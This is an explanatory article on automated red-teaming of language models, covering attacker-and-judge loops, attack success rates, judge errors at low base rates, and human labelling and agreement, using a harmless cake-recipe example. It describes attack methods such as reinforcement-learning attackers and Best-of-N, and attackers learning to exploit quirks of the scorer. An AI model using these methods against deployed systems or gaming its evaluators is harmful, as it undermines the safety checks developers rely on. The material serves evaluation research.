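# Automated red-teaming of AI models with few examples and unreliable harm labels

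## How automated red-teaming works and where scarce data and wrong labels enter

Red-teaming an AI model means looking for inputs that make it behave harmfully, so that the developer can fix the problems. Much of this work was first done by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 US crowdworkers to try to make language models misbehave in conversation. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from roughly 50 people.

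In automated red-teaming, one program, usually a language model, writes the attacks, and another decides which of them succeeded. Such a system can make hundreds of thousands of attempts, but it still depends on people for examples of the harm to start from and a reliable way to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. Both are usually scarce.

### The loop

Suppose a company decides that its cooking assistant must never give out a recipe for chocolate cake. Giving out the recipe stands in for harm, and the company wants to know whether any user message can make the assistant do it.

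The team starts from seeds, which are examples or descriptions of the harm, such as one old conversation in which the assistant broke a rule and a sentence stating that rule. An attacker turns the seeds into test inputs, and the assistant, here the target model, answers each one. A judge then labels each answer as a success or failure for the attacker. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a language model with a written criterion in its prompt. The attacker uses the labels to drop the wordings labelled as failures and refine the ones labelled as successes. Flagged answers also go onto a list for the team to read, repair or count.

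Feedback can be as simple as showing the attacker the target's last refusal and asking for a rewrite. It can also be used to train the attacker. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against financial-services guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Each round took four goals and generated 12 attacks for each. A scorer gave every answer a compliance score between 0 and 1, and the attacker's reward was one minus that score. Training then made attacks more likely if they had earned higher rewards than the others written for the same goal. Fifty rounds produce 2,400 attacks, and training can continue without a person labeling any of them.

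The usual summary of a run is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, gave the field its standard set-up, with a fixed list of behaviours and a common judge. For N test inputs x₁ to x_N aimed at a behaviour y, they define

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the target's answer and c is the judge, which returns 1 or 0. Whether the answer really was harmful appears nowhere in the formula.

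Published ASRs also differ in what they count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many studies count goals rather than attempts, and credit a goal if any of many attempts succeeds. An input that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98, so its success rate on the same model can be reported as 1% or 98%, depending on the counting method.

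Developers run the loop before release because a flaw is easiest to repair while few people can reach the model. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red because its existing red-teaming did not scale, and used the attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes a loop much like the one above, which discards failed attacks and develops promising ones further. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results by the number of attempts the attacker gets. If the attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n.

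### What runs short

Seeds are often the first thing to run short. Mazeika and colleagues condensed four companies' usage policies into one summary and then wrote their 510 behaviours largely by hand. A team with a single leaked cake recipe has far less to start from, and its attacker may spend the whole run on variations of that leak. Large developers have this problem too. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an earlier Claude model reviewed the alignment assessment and noted that scenario coverage was thin for certain rare but serious behaviours.

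Labelled outputs are a separate shortage, and running more attacks does not fix it. For *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), one author read 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave under the same attack and found only 48 harmful by the study's criterion. Only those 48 answers can be used to estimate how often a judge misses harm.

Some labels also need a person who knows the subject. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) says that human evaluation would have been preferable, but that judging whether a violation is harmful takes specialised expertise for its less familiar goals. The study used automated judges instead. Wan and colleagues found the same problem with human annotators. An annotator who could tell whether a piece of code would run could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

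Queries to the target model cost money, and an iterative method can use many of them on a single request. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. He abandoned an iterative campaign against Fable 5.1 because of the cost. The same method had covered only 27 of 55 subcategories against Fable 5.

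When labels and experts are scarce, red-teaming usually relies on an automated judge. The judge can supply as many labels as the search can use, but some of them are wrong.

### How labels go wrong

Random error is the mildest kind. A tired annotator might click the wrong button, or a model used as a judge might return different labels for the same answer on two runs. Repeated labeling reduces this error. If five independent labels are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

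Repeating a judgment does not correct systematic error, where a judge fails in the same way on every output of a certain kind. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a red-teaming tool that reported many successes. Most turned out to be refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase, which the scorer had matched. In the cooking case, the same scorer would count "I can't share a chocolate cake recipe" as a leak every time, even if asked five times. Liu and colleagues illustrate another version with the same harmless goal of obtaining a chocolate-cake recipe. The target gives out somebody's email address and phone number but no recipe. The judge records a success, although disclosing contact details is a different failure from the one being tested.

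Some outputs have no settled label. If the assistant gives a recipe for brownies, or a cake recipe with no quantities, neither label is wrong until the company decides what its rule covers. Wan and colleagues report a real case in which a model, asked for fake news, produced an absurd story about pirates. Two safety classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. Ganguli and colleagues declined to define "harmful", which they called complex and subjective, and had crowdworkers pick the worse of two answers instead. Collecting more votes on such cases measures how much careful people disagree but does not settle the label.

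### What small error rates do to rare harm

The damage these errors do depends on how rare the harm is. The base rate is the share of examined outputs that are really harmful. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful, which is the figure that matters to anyone reading the list of finds.

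Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR, for one answer per goal and error rates that are the same throughout, as

flagged share = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Precision is the first term on the right divided by the whole.

Suppose the cooking assistant produces 10,000 answers during a search and 10 of them contain the recipe. The judge has a recall of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, it flags 9.7 of the 10 leaks and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless answers, so only about 9% of the flagged answers are leaks. If 20% of the answers were leaks, about 96% of the answers flagged by the same judge would be leaks.

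| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Really harmful | 10 | 2,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 9.7 | 1,940 |
| Harmless and flagged | 99.9 | 80 |
| Total flagged | about 110 | 2,020 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 96% |
| ASR according to the judge | 1.1% | 20.2% |

With leaks at 20%, the list of finds is nearly all real and the ASR is almost exactly right. With leaks at one in a thousand, ten of every eleven finds are false and the ASR is eleven times too high. The judge has not changed at all. Its overall accuracy is even slightly better in the bad case, 99.0% against 98.6%, because nearly everything is harmless and it gets most of the harmless answers right. (A judge that flagged nothing would score 99.9%.)

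A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark and fail in a search. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, this judge would have a precision of 99%, but most of its flags are wrong once the base rate falls below about 1%. To reach 90% precision at one leak per thousand, with the same recall, it would need a false positive rate of roughly one in 9,000. A small test set cannot detect that difference. On 100 harmless examples, a judge with a false positive rate of 1% makes no mistakes more than a third of the time.

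A judge with 9% precision can still be useful. It has cut 10,000 answers to 110 and kept nearly all the leaks, and one person can read 110 answers in an afternoon. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red-teaming only aims at an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure can happen. A list with false entries is enough for that purpose if somebody checks it. The false entries become a problem when a team counts all the flags as failures or feeds them to the attacker unread.

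Many judges in use are worse than this one. Noumi and colleagues put simple pattern-matching scorers at a recall of roughly 0.9 and a false positive rate of roughly 0.3. If 5% of attempts really succeed, their precision is about 0.14. Wan and colleagues measured their figures at a base rate of 4.6%. They compared eight judges with their human labels, including a matcher for refusal phrases, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3, HarmBench's own classifier, and OpenAI's Moderation filter. The percentages here are calculated from their counts.

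| Judge | Missed, of 48 harmful | Wrongly flagged, of 992 harmless | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 22% |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 answers, which gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.6%, close to the 4.6% from human labels. But only 13 of the 58 were harmful according to those labels. The two rates were close because the number of harmless answers it flagged nearly matched the number of harmful ones it missed. The human labels come from a single annotator, and Wan and colleagues treat them as one reference, not as ground truth. If Llama Guard 3 kept its error rates from the table when only one output in a thousand was harmful, about 4% of the outputs it flagged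 would be harmful.

### Why a search does not average the errors out

The arithmetic above assumes a fixed false positive rate, but a search can change it. Suppose the cooking judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers but half of the refusals that repeat the words "chocolate cake recipe". Randomly chosen inputs produce few such refusals. An attacker that learns from the judge's labels is rewarded whenever the judge flags one, so it shifts toward inputs that produce more of them. After enough rounds, most of the answers could be refusals of that kind, and the false positive rate would be close to 50% on them. A team that had checked the judge beforehand on ordinary answers would have measured only 1%. This is distribution shift, a difference between the outputs on which a team checked the judge and the outputs on which it uses it.

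Missed harm also misdirects the search. If the judge overlooks a real leak, the attacker gets no reward for it and moves on. False flags and misses can partly offset each other in a fixed sample, but not in a search, because false flags attract the attacker and misses steer it away from real failures. Even an attacker that doesn't learn has a milder form of this problem if it makes many attempts and keeps the one with the highest score.

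Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels and found that the judges substantially overestimate attack success. False positives disproportionately inflated the measured success of popular attacks such as Best-of-N, which keeps trying random variations of a request. *AMT-X* (2026) presents a multi-turn attacker and uses the same jury of models to steer and grade the attack. It lists as a limitation that the attacker may be exploiting quirks of the scorer instead of weaknesses in the target.

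Franco had a panel of five other models re-judge every success that the in-loop scorer had flagged, and kept only those that at least four confirmed. This left 15.5% of the flagged successes for one attack on Opus 4.8 and 93.8% for a different attack on Fable 5.1. The panel members are also language models, and one labeled only 20% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four labeled between 58% and 67% harmful. The share of successes kept therefore measures disagreement between judges more than error. Still, the gap between the two attacks suggests that no single correction factor would fix the raw counts.

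Liu and colleagues caution that a scoring error does not necessarily show that the attacker learned to exploit it. Some false successes are accidents that would occur at about the same rate in any set of inputs. If the share of successes that are false rises from round to round while the judge stays the same, exploitation becomes the more likely explanation. Detecting such a rise requires human labels from early and late in the search.

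## Defining the harm and labelling the first examples

Checking a judge requires human labels, and people can only label consistently if they apply the same rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that red-teaming studies seldom state the rule they use. They distinguish the success criterion, which defines what counts as harm, from the judge, which applies that definition imperfectly. Without a criterion, a judge's accuracy is undefined. A precise criterion can still be a bad one. They give the example of a rule that an answer is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this rule, but it has nothing to do with safety.

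Chouldechova and colleagues also show what can go wrong without this step. Researchers studying jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) had written 160 requests meant to violate companies' usage policies, and reported success rates above 80% for the political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly violate it in one case and would not in two, while the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on those ten requests is therefore weak evidence that the models are unsafe.

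### Writing a rule that two people can apply

The cooking company's rule, that the assistant must never give out a recipe for chocolate cake, is too vague. A more usable version might be: "An answer is harmful if someone could bake a chocolate cake from it without looking anything up. Brownies do not count. Label the assistant's answer, however suspicious the request was." Two people applying this would soon find an answer it doesn't cover, such as a full recipe with no oven temperature. They would ask whoever owns the policy and add the decision to the rule as an example.

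The instruction to label only the answer matters a lot because a label on the prompt can't replace one on the answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models and compared each prompt's existing label with a label for each answer. The two matched on only 50.46% of pairs, mostly because prompts labelled malicious received safe answers. Part of the mismatch arose because some of the source datasets used "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions. At least one model answered harmfully on 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so on only 18.

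Some harms need more work before anyone can write a rule. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) began with a general concern that language models harm disabled users. They tested models by hand and held five workshops with more than 100 people with disabilities. They kept a category of harm only if it appeared in real outputs and the people affected recognised it as harm. They ended up with twelve categories, including physical harm, stereotyping and pity. In one example, a model tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. The wording is not offensive, and the two standard classifiers they tried flagged only 1% and 2% of the answers their annotators had labelled harmful.

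### Rating compliance or usefulness

A criterion also has to specify how much the model must do before an attack counts as a success. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any answer without an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt at the request, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful aim. If the cooking assistant replies "Sure, here's my favourite chocolate cake!" and then writes a poem, the attack succeeds only by the first standard. A recipe that leaves out the flour also meets the second, but only a working recipe meets the third.

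Under the strictest standard, simple scoring methods produce both false positives and false negatives. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a model can avoid refusing and still provide nothing useful, so a check for refusals can mistake a useless answer for a harmful one. A classifier for harmful content can flag toxic language that doesn't answer the request and miss a dangerous answer written in neutral language.

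*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) addresses this by splitting the judgment into separate questions. The grader judges whether the model refused, then scores how convincing and how specific the answer is, each from 1 to 5. This catches the poem, but it may not catch a confident, detailed recipe with the wrong amount of baking powder, because somebody who doesn't bake would find it both convincing and specific. Rating real usefulness takes an expert or a test, so teams often settle for measuring compliance.

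Maple and colleagues instead have annotators give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for legitimization, meaning how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and one for enablement, meaning how much it helps somebody carry the behaviour out. An answer that condemns chocolate cake and then gives the full recipe would score 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, a difference that a single yes-or-no label would hide.

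A document separate from the scoring guide sets the score at which an answer counts as a violation for each type of harm, so the organisation can change its policy without asking anyone to label the answers again. Maple and colleagues say that this makes disagreements easier to see, but that they have not shown it makes annotators agree more.

Compliance is the better measure of whether a model's refusals hold up, and most people can label it quickly. But it overstates how much danger the answers pose, and an attacker rewarded for compliance may learn to elicit answers that comply but contain nothing useful. A team with the resources should record compliance and usefulness separately, because it can't recover a usefulness rating later from a label that only records compliance.

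### Starting without a classifier

Many early automated methods began with an existing classifier for the harm. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that a developer with such a classifier can use it to filter the model's outputs, so red-teaming adds little. They proposed a framework for teams that start with only a rough idea of the harm, a situation they found earlier work had rarely addressed.

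The team first samples a large number of outputs from the target model and represents each as a vector, taken from the model's internal activations at the last token. A clustering algorithm groups similar vectors, and the team draws the same number of outputs from each group for labelling. In the cooking case, labellers would see some answers about allergies and some about broken ovens, whereas a random sample might be almost entirely answers about pasta. This spreads the labels over more kinds of behaviour, but it can't include a behaviour that never appeared in the original sample.

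People then label the selected outputs. If one label is rare, the team adds automatic paraphrases of examples with that label to balance the data. It trains five classifiers on the labelled data and uses them together as the judge. The team can also revise its idea of the harm after looking at the outputs.

Finally, the team uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, in this case the small language model GPT-2-large. The attacker's reward combines the classifiers' confidence that the target's answer is harmful with a diversity term, which is higher when the prompts in a batch are further apart in the target model's representation of them. Casper and colleagues added the diversity term because attackers in earlier work had tended to repeat a single prompt.

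They first tried this on GPT-2-xl, with toxic text as the harm and an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. The existing classifier labelled less than 1% of 80,000 sampled sentences toxic. The five classifiers trained on its labels correctly classified 76% of toxic sentences and over 99% of non-toxic ones. When the trained attackers prompted the target, the existing classifier labelled an average of 31% of its outputs toxic. Without the diversity term, the attacker produced prompts consisting almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the resulting outputs were toxic.

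The same stand-in classifier supplied the training labels and scored the result. The 31% therefore shows that an attacker trained against the new classifiers could also trigger the one they had learned from, but not how many of the outputs a person would call toxic.

### The CommonClaim labels and two failed controls

The second experiment used human labellers and targeted false statements from GPT-3 (text-davinci-002). Casper and colleagues narrowed the harm to obviously false statements. They asked labellers to mark a statement true if a typical adult would find it accurate, and false if a typical adult would find it inaccurate or misleading. After looking at the outputs, they added a third label, "neither", for opinions, vague claims, obscure facts and sentences that made no sense without context. Labellers had to answer six test questions correctly before starting. The resulting dataset,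 CommonClaim, has 20,000 statements with two independent labels each.

| The two labels | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| The same | 60.5% |
| One "neither", the other "true" or "false" | 27.7% |
| One "true", the other "false" | 11.7% |

To get one label per statement, Casper and colleagues recorded "neither" if both people had chosen it or if one had said "true" and the other "false". This group makes up 18% of the dataset, and roughly two-thirds of those statements are direct conflicts. A team that adds a third label should store the two kinds of case separately, because an output that both people find too vague to judge may need no action, while a conflict may mean that the rule is unclear.

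The classifiers trained on CommonClaim labelled 30% of the original GPT-3 statements false. After the attacker had trained against them, they labelled 74% of the answers to its prompts false. Those prompts were mostly about Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia, and Casper and colleagues considered the answers related to political misinformation. This is weak evidence that the attacks produced falsehoods, because the classifiers had recognised only 44% of the false statements in a validation set, their training data contained very little about politics, and many of the published answers are sentence fragments.

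As a control, Casper and colleagues trained classifiers on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. These classifiers labelled 61% of the original GPT-3 statements false, although human labellers had judged 22% of them false. The attacker raised the share labelled false to 95%, mostly with toxic and violent text that was neither true nor false. This text raised the attacker's score without producing the harm the team was looking for.

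The CREAK control doesn't show whether the "neither" label explains CommonClaim's better result, because it changed the data as well as the labels. The label could matter because a classifier with only two labels has to put nonsense in one of them. A further control kept the CommonClaim statements and all three label categories but replaced the human labellers with ChatGPT-3.5, which matched them on 54% of statements. That attack also failed, producing toxic text and strings of code-like words, so having a third label and using the target's own outputs was not enough. Validation accuracy also didn't predict which classifiers would stay reliable during an attack, since the ones trained on ChatGPT's labels recognised 63% of the statements that ChatGPT had called false. These results come from a few runs against one old model, and current models may be much better labellers than ChatGPT-3.5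 was.

### How much people disagree

Raw agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are. If harm is rare, two people who mark nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two labellers would match if each assigned labels at random but kept their own share of "harmful" labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

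Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 answers. One marked 161 harmful and the other 103, and they agreed on 92.57% of the answers. By chance, both would mark 1.5% of answers "harmful" and 76.4% "harmless", for a chance agreement of 77.9%. Kappa is then (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779), or about 0.66. It is much lower than the raw agreement because the two people agreed mostly on harmless answers. Of the 171 answers that at least one person marked harmful, both marked only 93. If each had marked half the answers harmful, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.85, so kappas from datasets with different amounts of harm are hard to compare.

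A team that reuses an existing dataset inherits its labels. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) deliberately selected prompts to which a set of classifiers gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and six university students relabelled them. The new label, reduced to safe or harmful, differed from the original for 27.5% of the prompts. Because of how the prompts were selected, this is not the error rate of WildGuardMix as a whole. Agreement between the students was also limited, with a kappa of only 0.55 on prompts that more than one of them labelled.

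The label changed from safe to harmful for 15.2% of prompts and from harmful to safe for 12.3%. The share of harmful prompts therefore rose by only about three percentage points, so a team comparing just the totals would have missed most of the disagreement.

Agreement can be even lower on answers whose harm is less obvious. In *DisaBench*, two of four annotators with relevant experience labelled each of 525 answers from three models. Their kappa averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. Annotators agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, while kappa for pity was 0.09. The published shares for CommonClaim imply a kappa of roughly 0.3.

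Kim and colleagues had a fifth person settle the 143 disputed answers. The harm rate was 17.5% among the answers on which both annotators had agreed, and 23.6% across all 525 answers after the fifth person settled the rest. The overall rate would have been about 13% if that person had called every disputed answer safe, and 40% if they had called every one harmful. The ranking of the three models was the same with or without the disputed answers, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any of the rates. The fifth person was an expert in red-teaming but did not have lived experience of disability, and Kim and colleagues report that this rater flagged fewer of the subtle harms.

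More training does not necessarily make raters agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to mental health questions on eight scales. The psychiatrists had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute session to practise using it together. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. Answers about suicide and self-harm produced some of the largest disagreements.

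The psychiatrists disagreed most consistently about whether an answer was clear enough about the limits of AI. One of them gave 92% of answers a 2 out of 5 on this scale. In interviews, that psychiatrist said a good score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. When the colleague gave a 4, the stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of cases.

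### Disagreement as error and as information

One view of such results is that there is a right label that people sometimes miss, and that the remedy is better instructions, screening and several votes per item. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found some disagreement of this kind by fitting simple rules to individual raters' labels in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user was offensive, even though the task was to rate the model's response, a mistake that clearer instructions should fix.

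Other disagreements in the same dataset exposed gaps in the policy. Some raters considered it unsafe for a model to change the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts labelled this safe, but the policy did not cover it. Groups of raters could also disagree. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the model replied with a friendly remark about Mount Everest, Millennial raters were more likely than older raters to call the response unsafe. A majority vote would preserve only one of these views.

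Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging expert ratings can destroy information. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another a 2, the average of 3 reflects a standard that neither holds. They recommend training and evaluation methods that preserve the disagreement.

Some labels may not reflect a settled opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared each annotator's ratings of differently worded versions of the same request. On a 100-point harm scale, 16.7% of the pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. Less consistent annotators also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them gives a better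 training signal.

A team doesn't have to adopt one view for the whole dataset. Oesterling and colleagues suggest handling each disagreement according to its cause: retraining people who misread the task, rewriting a policy that is ambiguous, and deliberating about whose view should count where values differ. The psychiatrists' dispute has more than one of these causes. Two people can easily agree on whether an answer says it comes from an AI. Whether every answer must say so is a policy decision that the company can make separately, much as Maple and colleagues separate scores from violations. Pity is harder to break down this way, and some disagreement about it will probably remain.

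The attacker still needs a single score for each answer. One reasonable choice is to reward the attacker only for the kinds of answer that labellers agree are harmful, and to report disputed answers separately with their individual labels. This makes the search less likely to optimise for one labeller's interpretation, but it also neglects harms that only some people recognise.

### Spending a small labelling budget

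Suppose the cooking company can pay for 300 labels, and each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. It can label 300 answers once, or 100 answers three times and take the majority. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two labels are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

| | One label each | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled | 300 | 100 |
| Error rate | 20% | 10.4% |
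| Expected wrong labels | 60 | about 10 |
| Expected correct labels | 240 | about 90 |

Single labels are usually better for exploring the target's behaviour and for training a classifier. They cover three times as many answers, and a classifier can tolerate a fair amount of random error because most of the labels on any common kind of answer will still be right.

Three labels per item are better when the team needs each item's label to be correct. The clearest case is the reference labels used to check a judge. Even a perfect judge would appear only 80% accurate against the single labels, compared with about 90% against the majority labels. Three labels are also better for the few seeds that start a search, since one wrong seed can misdirect many attempts. Repeated labels also help the team estimate how common the harm is if it can't correct for labelling errors. If 20% of answers were really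 harmful, the estimate would average 32% with single labels and 26% with majority labels.

The team can get the same majority label from fewer labels by collecting two for each answer and a third only when they differ, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. With these error rates, two people differ 32% of the time, so each answer needs 2.32 labels on average. The 300 labels then cover about 129 answers instead of 100, with the same 10.4% error rate.

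If harm is rare, it makes sense to relabel only the answers that somebody has marked harmful. Say 5% of answers are harmful and the team labels 200 of them once. On average it will mark 46 as harmful, of which 8 are. Labelling those 46 twice more brings the total to 292 labels. After a majority vote, the team has nearly 8 of the 10 harmful answers, along with about 14 false alarms. Labelling 100 answers three times each would have found between 4 and 5 harmful ones, with about 10 false alarms. Both lists need another check before use, but relabelling only the marked answers finds many more harmful ones for about the same money.

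All of this assumes that people make mistakes independently. CommonClaim's labellers marked the statement "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" as true because it is a common misconception. That was reasonable under their instructions, but it is the wrong label for a team that wants to find factual errors. Asking more people who believe the same thing will only make the label look more certain.

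Suppose half of the 20% error is shared, so that all labellers get the same 10% of answers wrong and make independent mistakes on the rest. A majority of three is then wrong about 13% of the time, and adding more labellers cannot bring that below 10%. Two labellers would also disagree on only 18% of answers, compared with 32% if all their errors were independent, so the labels would look more reliable even though voting corrects fewer of the errors.

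A team can look for this by including some answers whose correct label it knows from another source, such as a recipe that somebody has baked. It can also check which way people disagree. In 68 of the 78 disagreements in the sample from Mishra and colleagues, the same person marked the answer harmful and the other did not. Independent errors at equal rates would rarely produce such a lopsided split, so the two people probably applied different thresholds. Discussing a few of those answers would be a better use of time than collecting a third vote on all of them.

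It takes less work to find such differences before the main round of labelling than after it. Ferrao and colleagues had all six students label the same 30 prompts first, and finished writing the instructions after seeing where the labels differed. The students then took a median of 57 seconds per label, including writing a one-sentence description of what the user wanted. At that pace, 300 labels take just under five hours, but answers that need a psychiatrist or a chemist to judge them will cost far more to label.

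## Choosing a judge and checking it against people

Some kinds of judge learn from human labels, and every kind must be tested on a separate set of human labels to measure how often it is wrong.

### Kinds of judge

| Kind of judge | Labels needed to build it | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | None | Counts useless or harmless answers as successes |
| Deterministic check | None, but the harm must have a form that code can recognise | Misses rewordings and flags accidental matches |
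| Trained classifier | Many, often from an existing dataset | Misses harms outside the definition it learned |
| Prompted language model | None, or a few examples for the prompt | Varies with the model, the wording and the cutoff |

Refusal-phrase matching takes the least compute, but it counts any answer without a listed phrase as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the keyword judge counted a goal as achieved if any one of several answers lacked a listed phrase, so a single rambling answer would have been enough.

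A deterministic check looks for the harm itself. If the test is whether a model gives away a password, a program can search the answer for that password. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a language-model judge that missed such a leak. The target model said in French that it could not reveal the password, but revealed it in the same answer. The judge accepted the refusal and recorded no leak. An exact search would have found the password.

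Code can also judge very short answers better than a language model. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) used keyword matching on one benchmark because language models often mistook a legitimate "yes" or "no" for the result of an attack. It matched only whole words, since matching any string of letters also caused false alarms. The cooking company could search for flour, cocoa and an oven temperature. That would find most complete recipes, but it would also flag brownies, which the company's rule excludes, and miss a recipe that never mentions the oven.

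A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, which usually come from someone else. HarmBench's classifier, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, checks whether an answer is an instance of a described behaviour, while Llama Guard 3 checks whether the text itself is unsafe. A team can use either without labelling anything, but it then adopts the definition of harm used to label the training data. For example, OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and Wan and colleagues found that 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation.

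Such gaps can change which model appears safer. According to Wan and colleagues' human labels, one attack succeeded in 4.2% of Llama 2's answers and 5.0% of Llama 3's, a difference well within chance. HarmBench's classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, largely because it missed misinformation from Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama 3's refusals to help make bombs and other weapons.

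A prompted language model can apply the company's own rule from the first day, because the rule goes straight into the prompt. The judge is the combination of prompt, model and cutoff, and evidence about one combination may not hold for another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* acknowledges this limitation, since it used StrongREJECT's criteria with a Qwen3 model but the original accuracy checks used a different model. The ASR also depends on the cutoff. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% if answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful and 1.3% if only those rated 5 did.

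The choice of judge model can matter even more. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) ran five attacks against one Qwen model, using three language models as judges. For one attack, the reported success rate was 6% with a Qwen judge and 88% with a Gemma judge. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the gap comes partly from different answers and partly from different labels.

Breaking the judgment into steps seems to help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six judges on 400 human-labelled answers. The five judges that used prompts all ran on the same underlying model. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, matched the human labels on 92.3% of answers, and StrongREJECT's rubric matched them on 89.5%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse. The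 dataset of 400 answers came from the team that developed JADES, but JADES also ranked first on another group's dataset.

### A judge that never used one of its labels

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight language models the same answers and the same written rubric. The answers came from 900 prompts that combined 100 harmful requests with nine published kinds of attack. Each judge had to label every answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. These are the counts from five of the judges for answers by Gemma 3 12B:

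| Judge | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of the attacks as successful. It still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the answers, but a judge that labelled every answer a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges, criticises developers for usually validating judges by raw agreement, without correcting for chance.

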